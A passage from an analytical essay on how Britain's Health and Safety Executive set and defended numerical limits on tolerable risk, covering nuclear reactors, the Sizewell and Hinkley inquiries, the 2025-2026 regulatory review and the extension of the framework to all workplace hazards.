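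The multiplication is valid only if one failure does not make the other more likely, and people can break that condition. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the signals and suspended the emergency cooling of the core. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to carry out a test. If operators, through a similar misunderstanding, blocked the shutdown system on one in a thousand occasions when the pumps failed, the combined accident would happen about once in 100,000 years instead of once in 10 million. Making the shutdown equipment more reliable would hardly reduce that risk.

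HSE treated different kinds of human error differently. The figures already partly included mistakes in design and construction, because the failure rates came from equipment that people had built and modified in much the same way. Analysts had established models and data for operators' slips and lapses. Misunderstandings like those at Three Mile Island were harder to quantify, because too few had occurred to estimate a frequency for any particular design. Analysts could examine a plant's defences against them, such as clear alarms, independent supervisors and built-in delays, and judge which of two plants was safer, but not how often either would fail. Modern designs therefore needed no human intervention for the first half hour after a shutdown, so that operators had time to think. HSE also would not credit safety software with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, and it insisted on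 a simpler hard-wired system as a backup.

HSE concluded that a plant could be designed so that human factors would raise the chance of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. This was a judgement, and HSE showed no calculation for it. But it argued that analysts could put an upper bound on the contribution from misunderstandings, because errors for which there are few data must be very rare.

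That argument is inadequate for risks this small. If 35 reactors, about the number then running in Britain, had each run for 20 years, they would have accumulated 700 reactor-years of experience. An error that causes a disaster once in 10,000 reactor-years would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of causing one in that time. Yet such disasters would be ten times as frequent as a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows. So an error can cause disasters too rarely to appear in the data and still be the main source of risk.

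HSE acknowledged that the results were rough. It wrote that a calculated chance of 1 in a million should not be taken literally. The figure means that the risk is about a hundred times smaller than risks people can judge from experience, such as being killed in a motor accident.

### From a limit on the programme to a limit on each plant

Allowing for human error greatly changed the comparison with Canvey. In 1988 HSE suggested that a programme of 20 modern reactors might be about ten times less likely than Canvey to cause an accident of similar size. That implies a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year for the programme and 1 in a million for each reactor. HSE's calculation took little account of human error. In 1992, with human error included as far as practicable, the estimated risk from 20 to 50 reactors was about the same as Canvey's, which implies a risk for each reactor four to ten times higher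 than in 1988.

The 1988 edition had also set a limit for the programme as a whole, under which one considerable accident in 10,000 years at any of its reactors would be just tolerable. HSE dropped this limit in 1992 because, it said, nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing companies might propose stations that government would have to decide on one at a time. A decision on the total would also have to take in the benefits of nuclear power and the harm from alternatives such as fossil fuels, so estimates of risk could not settle it alone. HSE accepted that there "clearly is some maximum" number of reactors that could be tolerated, but thought it difficult or impossible to specify. It chose instead to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant.

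HSE estimated in 1992 that a programme of 20 to 50 reactors had a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000 of killing some hundreds of people. If the "considerable accident" of 1988 was of roughly this size, such a programme would have carried twice the risk the old limit allowed. That would mean HSE withdrew the limit just as its own estimates had made it hard to meet. HSE did not mention this, and nothing in the document shows that it influenced the decision.

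The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) assessment principles set the limit for each plant. An accident that releases enough radioactivity to cause between one hundred and several hundred eventual cancer deaths must have a frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million. Ten plants exactly at this limit would have a combined frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the 1988 allowance for the whole programme. Twenty would match the figure for Canvey, and 35 would reach about 1 in 2,900 a year. Actual modern plants should be below the limit. The Independent reported that HSE was unable to estimate the risks of the older plants, so there was no figure for them to include in the total.

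For sites with several plants, the inspectors argued that if each plant met the principles, a risk a few times higher for the whole site would still be acceptable. This does not settle what risk is acceptable for the country as a whole, and HSE had written that what matters is the risk from "the whole family of plants". Each new station adds only a little to the total, so a government that decides on each one separately may never see a reason to consider the total. HSE said that any judgement on the combined risk would have to rest on a very broad estimate, but it did not say who should make that judgement or when.

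### From bearing a risk to imposing it

The limits for individuals assume that what people bear shows what others may impose on them. That inference can be challenged even for workers. In *The Principle of Acceptable Risk*, a paper for an engineering symposium, Gadian asked whether it can ever be totally acceptable and morally justifiable for a man to risk his life or health in a task whose ultimate aim is to enrich society or somebody else.

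*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a critical guide written for the American nuclear regulator, treated the acceptability of a risk as a matter of choosing between options, each with benefits as well as dangers. A miner who takes a job with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death accepts the whole job, including the wage, over his other options. He would not necessarily accept the same chance of death without the wage. HSE described its own comparisons as risks that people accept "for a personal benefit (such as pay at work)". A plant's neighbours receive no such pay, though HSE mentioned that the French electricity company offered people near its nuclear stations cheaper power and subsidised local amenities.

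If the pit is the only large employer in the district, the miner may stay only because unemployment would be worse. A limit based on such choices loosens as workers' prospects worsen, which is backwards for a standard meant to protect them. It should also tighten as dangerous trades become safer, because the highest risk workers ordinarily accept would fall.

And people can accept only the risks they know about. HSE acknowledged that statistics on industrial disease were poor, since the link between a death and a person's work may be discovered only long afterwards. Its example was asbestos, which had led to the early deaths of many thousands of people exposed to it at work. Exposure to a risk that workers don't know about is poor evidence of what they will tolerate.

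In an appendix on costs and benefits, HSE relied on research by the same critics, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, into people's attitudes to risk. The value that people put on reducing a risk depends on whether they chose it, what they gain from it, whether they feel in control, how familiar it is and whether it involves a dreaded form of death. HSE said that researchers still had to work out numerical weights for these differences. The factor of ten between workers and the public is such a weight, and HSE had adopted it without that research.

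The Royal Society's update of its 1983 report also went beyond calculating risks to consider how the public perceives them. A commentator in The Independent welcomed the change, and thought that calculating how often a refinery's tanks might explode was almost trivial compared with the moral question of who bears the risk when somebody builds it at the bottom of the garden.

HSE had answers to much of this. It presented the comparisons as an aid to judgement, and never claimed that a risk is tolerable merely because another of the same size exists. It also thought people could quite reasonably refuse a particular kind of risk after finding out what is known about it, provided they also considered the risks of the alternative (coal and oil also kill people). These answers are sensible for comparisons in general, but they don't fit the worker limit very well, because the comparison with dangerous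 trades is the only support for that figure. Without it, HSE would have had no particular reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 3,000.

The duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable is a better answer. In practice, workers at nuclear power stations ran an average risk of at most 1 in 10,000, a tenth of their limit, and most neighbours ran a risk about a hundredth of the limit set for them. The weak derivation of a limit matters less when operators do so much better than it requires. But a few workers received close to the maximum dose, and for them the choice between a limit of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 3,000 would have mattered.

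The last answer from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was that it could explain the risks and safeguards, but Parliament and the public had to weigh them against the benefits of nuclear power and decide. This is a persuasive account of who should decide whether Britain has nuclear stations at all. It is less persuasive for the limits, because HSE was already applying them. Under its assessment principles of the same year, a proposed plant had to meet the limits before inspectors would consider it for a licence.

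## Sizewell B and Hinkley Point: how the figures were put to the public

HSE's position that Parliament and the public should decide about nuclear power is more convincing if the public also had a say in the limits. People had two formal chances to influence the limits, a consultation in 1988 and a planning inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, where HSE gave evidence on its figures. Both followed from an earlier inquiry into the Sizewell B station on the Suffolk coast.

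### What Layfield asked for

Sir Frank Layfield held the Sizewell inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985. The applicant was the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that ran the power stations of England and Wales. The safety volume of his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987), covers radiation doses, accidents, leukaemia near Sizewell, criticism of the official safety criteria and public confidence in nuclear power.

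Layfield found that people had too little information to understand the basis on which the authorities regulated nuclear safety. In a passage HSE quotes, he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, starting with a document on which the public, experts and Parliament could comment.

HSE described this attitude as new. Until then, experts had mostly discussed industrial risk among themselves. Many thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and some said openly that a public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE disagreed, because many people clearly were bothered.

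Layfield seems to have wanted information to come first, then opinion, then guidelines that took account of that opinion. HSE combined these steps by including proposed limits in its 1988 document. People could object to a figure, but nobody had first asked them how much risk they were willing to live with.

Sizewell B, the station that prompted Layfield's request, received its site licence before HSE explained to the public what risk it considered tolerable. According to Hansard (1987), the inspectorate had already issued the licence by December 1987, when HSE was still planning to publish its discussion document in the new year.

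### Twenty-four responses

HSE published the document on 4 February 1988, and the Health and Safety Commission invited comments by 6 May. The energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told MPs that the Commission had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and that it would form its own view only after considering the comments (Hansard, 1988).

The figures attracted little attention in the House of Lords. When a minister presented the document there in March, four peers questioned him (Hansard 1988). They asked about the number of nuclear inspectors, radioactive waste, the date of the next station and a test at the Trawsfynydd power station in North Wales, but not about any level of risk. The Trawsfynydd test had drawn a stronger public reaction than the figures. Local concern made the CEGB postpone it at the last moment, and the minister said the company would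 give residents a full presentation before any similar test. The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applied to every large plant in the country, so it gave no particular community the same reason to protest.

Parkinson reported in July that 24 organisations and individuals had responded (Hansard, 1988). By comparison, about a thousand people had attended a single meeting on Canvey Island ten years earlier.

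By then the Commission had accepted the view of its Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations that the risks proposed for new stations should be tolerable for the present and planned programme of pressurised water reactors, the type proposed at Sizewell and Hinkley, provided that strict and comprehensive regulation continued. This endorsement was narrower than the limits needed. It covered new reactors of one type, whereas HSE meant 1 in 10,000 to apply to any large industrial plant. It also depended on regulation staying strict, so a station could meet the figure and still lose the committee's approval if inspection became lax.

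People outside the Commission could not compare this conclusion with the objections, because the Commission had not yet published the comments. HSE wrote in 1992 that the Commission published them in November 1988, but Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, gave the date as 9 January when he answered a question in February 1989 (Hansard, 1989). January is more likely, because Spicer was speaking only weeks after that date. November could be the date on the volume, which would reconcile the two accounts, though neither mentions a delay.

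Whichever date is right, the comments came out at least three months after the Commission had decided. If they came out in January, opponents of the Hinkley station would have had at most five weeks to read and use them before HSE gave its evidence on tolerability there, which it had done by 14 February.

Neither Parkinson nor HSE, in its 1992 account of the consultation, named the 24 respondents or described their objections. HSE said its revised edition took account of public comment. But it did not say which respondents, if any, had prompted its changes to the limits, so it is hard to tell whether the consultation altered anything.

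### Barnes's two figures

The Hinkley inquiry, under Michael Barnes QC, was a more demanding test because opponents could cross-examine witnesses. In February 1989 the Labour MP Paul Flynn asked whether the energy secretary would submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination. Spicer answered that the energy secretary would not, and that HSE had already given evidence on the subject (Hansard, 1989).

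HSE had to defend the figures at the one hearing where opponents could question them in detail, but the ministers who would make the final decision offered no evidence there about what was tolerable.

The government was still waiting for Barnes's report in May 1990 (Hansard 1990), and the report appeared later that year. By HSE's account, Barnes largely accepted the Tolerability document as a clear and accurate description of the risks and of the standards HSE applied. But he proposed his own limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public and 1 in 5,000 a year for the average risk to workers at a plant.

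HSE read the first figure as Barnes's condition for finding Hinkley Point C acceptable, not as a limit for every industrial plant in the country. It therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

As at Canvey, there is a good reason to hold new plants to a stricter standard than old ones. But HSE applied its stricter standard only to new nuclear stations. A new chemical works could still expose a neighbour to ten times the risk that HSE expected of a new nuclear station, even though its owner was just as free to choose another site or a safer design. HSE gave no reason for excluding new plants in other industries.

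Changing the figure from a limit to a benchmark also made it less strict. Under a limit, a station fails if it exposes even one person to a higher risk. A benchmark is a level that new plant "should generally meet", and HSE expected that a few people near a station built to its principles might face a risk slightly above 1 in 100,000. Barnes's figure, as he worded it, might therefore have ruled out a station that HSE considered satisfactory.

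HSE declined to use the second figure as a standard because an average depends on who is counted, but it could have solved this by specifying the group, such as everyone who regularly works with radiation. The figure would have made little difference at power stations, where the average risk was already 1 in 10,000 or lower. It would have required an improvement at the nuclear installations with the highest average doses, where the risk was about 1 in 4,000.

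Barnes's inquiry nevertheless led HSE to expect new nuclear stations to be ten times safer for their neighbours than the general limit required, a change the consultation had not visibly produced.

### How public the inquiries were

Critics of these inquiries have doubted that objectors could take part on equal terms. The CEGB could pay for lawyers and engineers out of its income from electricity, while objectors at Sizewell had to find their own money. *Sizewell B: An Anatomy of the Inquiry* (1988), by Timothy O'Riordan, Ray Kemp and Michael Purdue, discusses this imbalance. Money matters a great deal when the dispute is about very small probabilities, because an objector who wants to challenge an estimate of 1 in a million needs specialists who can trace hundreds of possible failures through a reactor design. If nobody could afford to redo the calculation, its survival at the inquiry is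 only weak evidence that it was right.

In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), Brian Wynne made a deeper criticism of the 1977 inquiry into a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Windscale. He argued that the inquiry treated a conflict about values and trust as a disagreement about facts, which a judge could settle by hearing the evidence. People who distrusted the nuclear industry then had to express their distrust as a technical objection, and they lost when the experts answered it.

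HSE tried harder than most to avoid this. It wrote for the general public and acknowledged that people may have ethical objections to an activity or doubt what experts tell them, though it took its own advice from a narrow group. The seven people it thanked for the 1992 edition included the director of the National Radiological Protection Board, a former deputy head of HSE, an Oxford psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the chairman of an industrial gas company, but nobody who spoke for the people living near a plant.

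A technical method that an inquiry had accepted could also become part of the general standards. In December 1988 the inspectorate amended its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1982), after Layfield had asked it to remove avoidable inconsistencies with the CEGB's own criteria. The amended text limited the total frequency of accidents leading to an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to 1 in a million per reactor per year, and the frequency of any single such accident to a tenth of that. The inspectors said they wanted to recognise the procedure used to assess Sizewell B, which the inquiry had accepted as valid. The inquiry's acceptance was a sensible reason to adopt a method of calculation, but it doesn't show that the public had found the resulting level of risk tolerable.

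Another complaint, that inquiries took the need for nuclear power for granted, is too simple for Hinkley. The Mills Archive's *Hinkley Point Public Enquiries; Nine Volumes* (1990) lists the volumes of Barnes's report by title, and they include one on the need for generating capacity, one on government policy and the economics of the reactor, and one on other ways of generating electricity. Taking the need for granted would be a serious fault, because HSE calls a risk tolerable only for the sake of a benefit, and people cannot judge whether the risk is worth it unless they can question the benefit.

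Objectors could therefore argue about need, but the inspector who heard them could only advise. The energy secretary made the decision, and he granted consent. Hansard's *Hinkley Point C inquiry* records that Flynn later asked what thought he had given to a parliamentary debate on Barnes's recommendations before granting consent.

Ministers defended the inquiries as a thorough check on safety. When Ken Livingstone asked in 1991 about an explosion of the reactor vessel at Sizewell B, the minister referred him to both inquiry reports and to the inspectorate's examination of the CEGB's safety cases (Hansard, 1991). HSE argued that no calculation can remove people's disagreements about the dangers of nuclear power, its benefits and the ethics of imposing it. It concluded that society has to settle them as it settles other large questions of costs and benefits, by "public discussion and through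 our representative institutions and legal processes".

The defenders can point out that HSE published its reasoning because Layfield asked for it, and set a stricter figure for new stations because of Barnes. Objectors who failed to stop a station may still have had a fair hearing. HSE also made its licensing decisions on safety grounds alone, independently of government departments and the nuclear industry.

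These are good arguments for the inquiries as a way of testing evidence, but weaker arguments that the public endorsed the limits. They hardly apply outside the nuclear industry. Someone living beside a chemical works had little reason to answer a consultation about nuclear power stations or attend a hearing in Somerset, but the same limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to them. HSE did not consult on extending its approach to all hazards at work until 1999.

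### Who should define tolerability: the review of 2025 and 2026

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over the licensing of nuclear sites, describes the tolerability of risk as "at the heart of" its framework for decisions. In 2025 the government appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation, with the aim of building stations faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. Fingleton (2025) argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that some of ONR's numerical targets had become far too strict.

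His main example was ONR's objective for the dose to people outside a site in normal operation, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR calculates it by dividing the risk that HSE considers broadly acceptable, 1 in a million a year, by the risk of fatal cancer from radiation, 5 per cent per sievert. The standard model of radiation risk applies that same rate to any dose, however small. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times the objective, mostly from natural sources and medicine. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts.

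The comparison shows that the objective is small, but it has the same limitation as HSE's comparison with road deaths, because people who live with natural radiation have not agreed to let a company add to it. Fingleton's point about cost is stronger. ONR says that its objectives are only for deciding when inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, but according to the taskforce, companies and inspectors treat them as targets. In one case, the designers of a proposed reactor added expensive air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that is the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would have lowered a neighbour's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million.

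Fingleton also objected that ONR's predecessors had lowered some objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed. HSE had reasoned similarly when it adopted Barnes's benchmark partly because new stations could achieve it. A regulator that tightens its figures whenever the industry improves will keep reducing the risk, but its figures will no longer show how much risk people will tolerate, only what engineers can achieve.

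International bodies recommend that a single site should expose the public to no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year. Under the standard model, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 67,000, fifteen times the broadly acceptable level and somewhat above Barnes's benchmark. Fingleton wanted ONR's targets to be consistent with international standards, but did not propose this figure as the new objective.

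He also wanted to change the effect of the lower boundary. At present, an operator must reduce even a broadly acceptable risk further if that is reasonably practicable. Under his proposal, ministers would direct ONR to treat such a risk as low enough unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". In most cases, the operator's duty would then end at the level where inspectors stop asking for improvements.

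The taskforce recommended that government define tolerability for the nuclear sector, because this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks, and that regulators then apply the definition. It thought regulators had made the judgement themselves only because ministers had failed to. The law firm Stephenson Harwood makes a similar argument in *Too Close To Home* (2026) about ONR's limits for the number of people living near a reactor. It says that deciding what risk to the public is acceptable is inherently political, and that governments make such judgements every day in medicine, transport and housing.

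This would close the gap that opened at Hinkley, where ministers left HSE to defend the figures. Ministers, unlike a regulator, can be voted out. But the government also wants the stations built. Fingleton took its commitment to nuclear power as given, and his recommendation on tolerability assigned the task to three departments with no step for finding out what the public thinks. He warned the prime minister that people would tell him he needed time to "consider, consult and dilute", and urged him to resist. The taskforce had issued two calls for evidence and held workshops that included campaign groups, but its report does not attribute the responses, partly so that people would speak openly. The Commission, by contrast, had published every comment it received on the 1988 document.

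In its March 2026 reply, *Building our nuclear nation*, the UK government accepted responsibility for defining tolerability but gave the work to an independent expert panel, which was to report by June. The panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework and compare this with practice abroad and in other dangerous industries. It could not reconsider the framework, its indicative figures, the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation.

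These restrictions leave the panel little room to change the dose objective. As long as the broadly acceptable level stays at 1 in a million and the risk factor at 5 per cent per sievert, dividing the first by the second gives 0.02 millisieverts. The panel can justify a higher objective only by advising ONR to stop deriving it from the broadly acceptable level. Its remit lets it consider whether that derivation is appropriate.

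Two of the government's other plans would affect the older justifications more. It intends to let ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security. HSE had decided licences on safety alone and left the benefits to Parliament. The government also plans to define in law when the cost of a precaution is out of proportion to the risk. The test of "gross disproportion" favours safety. Fingleton thought the law on it unclear, since a Supreme Court judge had called the phrase an unjustified gloss on the statute. The government promised to consult industry and trade unions so that the change would not reduce protection for workers or the public, but it did not mention consulting people who live near nuclear sites.

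The ONR's *experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) describes a separate body that oversees the reforms as a whole. It is made up of senior figures from government, regulators and industry, along with members of the original taskforce.

The public could comment on ONR's revised safety principles from 27 July to 18 September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR expects to publish the final version in December. The principles are meant to apply the new definition of tolerability. But Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the government's clarification of its risk definitions was more than 90 days late, by a think tank's count. If so, people had to comment on the principles before the government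 had clarified what it meant by a tolerable risk.

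## Reducing Risks, Protecting People: the figures extended to all work hazards

In May 1999 HSE published a draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which applied the method of its nuclear document to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act. The Act covers much more than factories and mines. HSE had come under pressure to protect the public at golf courses, riding stables and pop concerts, where few people are at work.

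HSE wanted one framework so that its decisions about very different hazards would be consistent. It also had a political reason to explain those decisions, because people had to rely on regulators at a time when their trust in experts was declining. They had to do so, HSE observed, because they could no longer avoid many modern risks or judge them unaided. Someone who refuses to travel by car or plane may lose a promotion, and a new chemical may cause harm years after exposure. Controversies over BSE (the cattle disease that had spread to people), food safety and the railways had strengthened the demand for openness before HSE published the final version in December 2001.

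HSE received more than 150 responses to the draft, compared with 24 in 1988, and many were joint replies from several interested parties. HSE described most as favourable. Respondents welcomed the extension beyond nuclear power, and none identified an area where the proposed tolerability criteria would create difficulties. Limits that cause no difficulty for any industry probably require little of it. HSE did not name the respondents in its preface or say how many of them spoke for people exposed to the risks.

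None of the changes HSE listed in the preface concerned a figure. Some readers had thought HSE was moving away from basing decisions on risk, so it wrote more about risk assessment and the role of good practice. Others wanted to copy its method in their own companies. HSE replied that the document explained how a regulator decides and was not guidance for employers, though they could imitate it if they allowed for the difference. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* (2002) reports that the Commission's chairman, Bill Callaghan, said at the launch that the Commission was "not against risk" and that its job was to see that employers controlled risks properly.

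### Societal concerns

The largest change from the nuclear document was that HSE now judged whether a hazard was intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable by societal concerns as well as individual risk. A hazard could therefore be intolerable even if nobody's own chance of dying from it was high.

HSE expected such concerns where an accident could kill many people at once, where people find the danger hard to judge, where it falls on children or other vulnerable groups, or where some people bear the risk and others benefit. Familiar hazards that people choose for themselves seldom raise such concerns.

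HSE's main example was outdoor adventure for young people. Four of them died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and the government normally reserved licensing for things like explosives factories and nuclear plants. But ministers asked the Commission to consult on a licensing scheme. Respondents supported it, and it came into force in 1996. HSE thought that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take children into danger for the sake of their development.

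Domestic gas is a similar case. In the late 1990s it killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm action against landlords who had skipped cheap safety checks, because the victims were often young tenants who could not control the risk, an unfairness hidden by the average over the whole population.

The danger is that regulation will follow publicity. HSE described how news coverage and disputes between experts can amplify a small risk, and it warned that rules made in response to a passing alarm carry "heavy penalties". But passing alarms are hard to recognise at the time, since HSE said that they turn out to be transitory with hindsight.

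*Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, research published by HSE, describes society as a collection of groups whose concerns commonly conflict. The definition of "tolerable" depends on the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with a risk. If the paper is right, that willingness may not exist for the most disputed hazards. Where it doesn't, an official has to decide whose concerns prevail.

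In another project, HSE's *Public dialogue on train protection*, members of the public discussed railway safety in workshops, and delegates from these then met experts at a conference. Participants thought trains were safe and saw safety as part of what they paid for with their ticket, but they still wanted improvements such as better maintenance and staff training. Their view is hard to express as a maximum probability of death, but it fits HSE's idea that people tolerate a risk on condition that somebody keeps reducing it.

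HSE would take account of societal concerns when it wrote regulations and guidance, so companies had only to carry out the measures these contained and did not have to judge those concerns themselves. Parliament was to decide whether an activity should exist at all, as with nuclear power.

### Good practice before calculation

HSE expected every employer to begin with recognised good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". Good practice could come from legislation, official codes and guidance, standards bodies or trade and professional associations. Further risk assessment would determine what precautions were needed only where no good practice existed or HSE thought it inadequate. A factory therefore had to guard the moving parts of a machine used for only five minutes a year, even though a calculation might show that the risk was negligible.

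HSE assessed the risk to a "hypothetical person" with a fixed pattern of exposure, so that employers could not meet the limit on individual risk by rotating staff. Suppose a job carries a 1 in 500 yearly chance of death, twice the limit for workers. If two people each did it for six months, each would face a 1 in 1,000 chance over the year, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. HSE required the same precautions for short exposures as for long ones.

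HSE denied that it was abandoning risk assessment, since it had used risk assessment to develop its own standards of good practice. That answer is fair for the standards HSE wrote but less convincing for those an industry wrote for itself, although HSE checked whether safety specialists generally accepted them.

Many assessments involved no probabilities. In 1993, HSE's investigators watched showmen set up, run and dismantle the rides at Pinner Fair, which draws about 50,000 people into a few narrow streets in north-west London. They compared what they saw with codes of practice, listened to residents and the police, and ranked the risks from "very low" to "very high". The organisers changed the layout and procedures, and a year later HSE found significant improvements.

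The three regions also meant something different for toxic substances. For chemicals that can cause cancer or asthma and have no known safe dose, the law set a maximum exposure limit, which HSE placed at the boundary of the intolerable region. An advisory committee of employers, employees and scientists recommended the limit based on what good practice could reasonably achieve in the job where exposure was hardest to control, rather than on the 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The Commission then consulted the public. "Intolerable" here meant worse than the worst-placed employer could reasonably manage, a standard based more on technology than on what workers are willing to bear.

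New hazards are the hardest case because good practice has had no time to develop. When HSE had good reason to fear serious harm but was too uncertain to estimate the risk, it invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction. It then worked from credible accident scenarios and assumed, for instance, that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. This approach can justify strict controls, but it cannot show whether a risk is above or below 1 in 10,000.

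### Fifty deaths in one accident

The 50-death criterion, which HSE had taken from Canvey, covers only some of these hazards. HSE applied it to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant and storage that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It warned that the figure might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, although in 1992 it had compared reactors with the flooding of London.

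The restriction to one company's plant matters at a place like Canvey, where people lived beside several companies' plants. Under the 2001 definition, five neighbouring companies could each run a risk just under 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 people, and all would meet the criterion. The town beside them would face a combined risk of nearly 1 in 1,000 a year.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors who enforce the major-accident regulations (COMAH), later extended the single point to accidents of other sizes. It places the point on an FN limit line with a slope of -1 on logarithmic scales (α = 1, the risk-neutral case). The line allows a fatal accident once in 100 years and an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. A site exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 would average 0.075 deaths a year, or one every 13 years. That is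 a lot for a single site, which suggests the line does little to restrict smaller accidents.

HSE also changed its term for risks above the line from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high". Inspectors were not to enforce reductions in a risk that was high only because many people might die together. Companies were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily, and could leave larger ones until they replaced old equipment. This policy contradicts HSE's definition of an intolerable risk as one that an operator must reduce whatever the cost, but it is consistent with HSE's restraint towards the fifty or so sites it believed to be above the limit.

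The guidance also retreated from the extra weight that one of the inspectors' methods for comparing sites had given to large accidents. That weighting was based on the assumption that people mind many deaths in one accident more than the same number in separate accidents. HSE reported that recent research had questioned the weighting, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. The usual argument for a steep limit line depends on the same assumption.

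In 2007 HSE consulted on whether companies and planners should take societal risk into account. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that a large majority of respondents agreed that they should, while the chemical industry feared that strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad. According to HSE's *Societal Risk*, HSE and government departments turned to a small group of specialists from universities, industry and government to settle the technical questions respondents had raised. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the government had still not decided how to take societal risk into account in practice.

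### Limits that "rarely bite"

HSE admitted that its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". The limit for workers was a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. In 1999–2000, work killed about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,600 in mining, quarrying and offshore oil and gas, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. The comparison makes industry look somewhat safer than it was, because these figures are averages and HSE had derived the limit from the most dangerous trades within an industry. The farming figure also excludes sea fishing. But even a trade with ten times the average risk for mining would have been below the limit.

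HSE gave two reasons. First, hazards that expose anyone to such a high risk nearly always raise societal concerns too, and these often play a far greater part in the decision. Second, the limits were based on the activities hardest to control and reflected international agreements, and most British industries did much better. To bring risks down to the bottom of the tolerable region or below it, HSE relied on good practice and the duty to reduce risks, so on this account the upper limit is a backstop for exceptional cases.

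That answer understates the limit's effect. The multiplier in the "gross disproportion" test grows with the risk, and inspectors use the limits to judge what counts as high. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous installations, the multiplier is at least 10 at the boundary of the intolerable region and at least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable level. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. An operator just below the limit might therefore have to spend £10 million or more for each expected death averted, compared with £1 million or £2 million for an operator with a very low risk.

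If HSE lowered the limit for the public from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000, a plant with a risk of 1 in 40,000 would still be legal but would now be close to the limit. Inspectors would expect a more thorough analysis and a larger multiplier, and precautions that had been too expensive might become compulsory. So a limit that nobody exceeds can still affect what operators spend, and its weak derivation matters more than you would think from the low death rates.

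HSE also acknowledged that society may reject a risk that experts regard as adequately controlled, either because most people doubt that operators will always take the precautions or because they think nobody should run the risk at all. HSE would then treat the activity as intolerable and consider banning it. A low estimated risk is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an activity to be tolerable.

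Such bans were rare. One prohibited people under 18 from doing certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture, and a public consultation had confirmed that people still objected to employing under-18s in those jobs. HSE contrasted this ban with the one on 2-naphthylamine, a powerful carcinogen that the law banned because its physical properties make exposure so difficult to control. HSE thought it could usually calm public concern by regulating more strictly, with a licensing system if necessary.

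This admission makes the framework easier to defend to the public, since the people at risk do not have to argue in the experts' terms. They can object that they distrust the operator, the kind of objection Wynne thought the Windscale inquiry had failed to consider. But HSE looked for society's view in "existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms", where a national majority that gains from a plant can outvote the town next to it. The thousand people who came to the meeting on Canvey would not have been enough by themselves to establish that view.

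### An explanation becomes a set of targets

Companies adopted HSE's figures as targets for their own plants, although HSE had called them guidelines and had not written them for this use. Stanley and colleagues, who work as safety consultants, found that COMAH sites with their own criteria usually had to show that these were at least as strict as HSE's, so the official figures became a requirement in practice.

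The conversion is difficult because HSE's limits cover all the risks to a person or a whole site, while engineers usually design safeguards for one accident at a time. In layer of protection analysis, a common method, they multiply the frequency of a fault by the chance that each independent safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. If the accident would still be ten times too frequent, the plant needs another safeguard that fails at most one time in ten when it is needed.

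Stanley and colleagues proposed targets based on HSE's limit line. They started at a tenth of the limit for existing sites, which is the middle of the tolerable region, and at a hundredth for new sites, which is the broadly acceptable boundary. They then divided both figures by ten, on the rough assumption that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar size.

| Deaths | HSE's limit line, whole site | Target for one accident, existing site | Target for one accident, new site |
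|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

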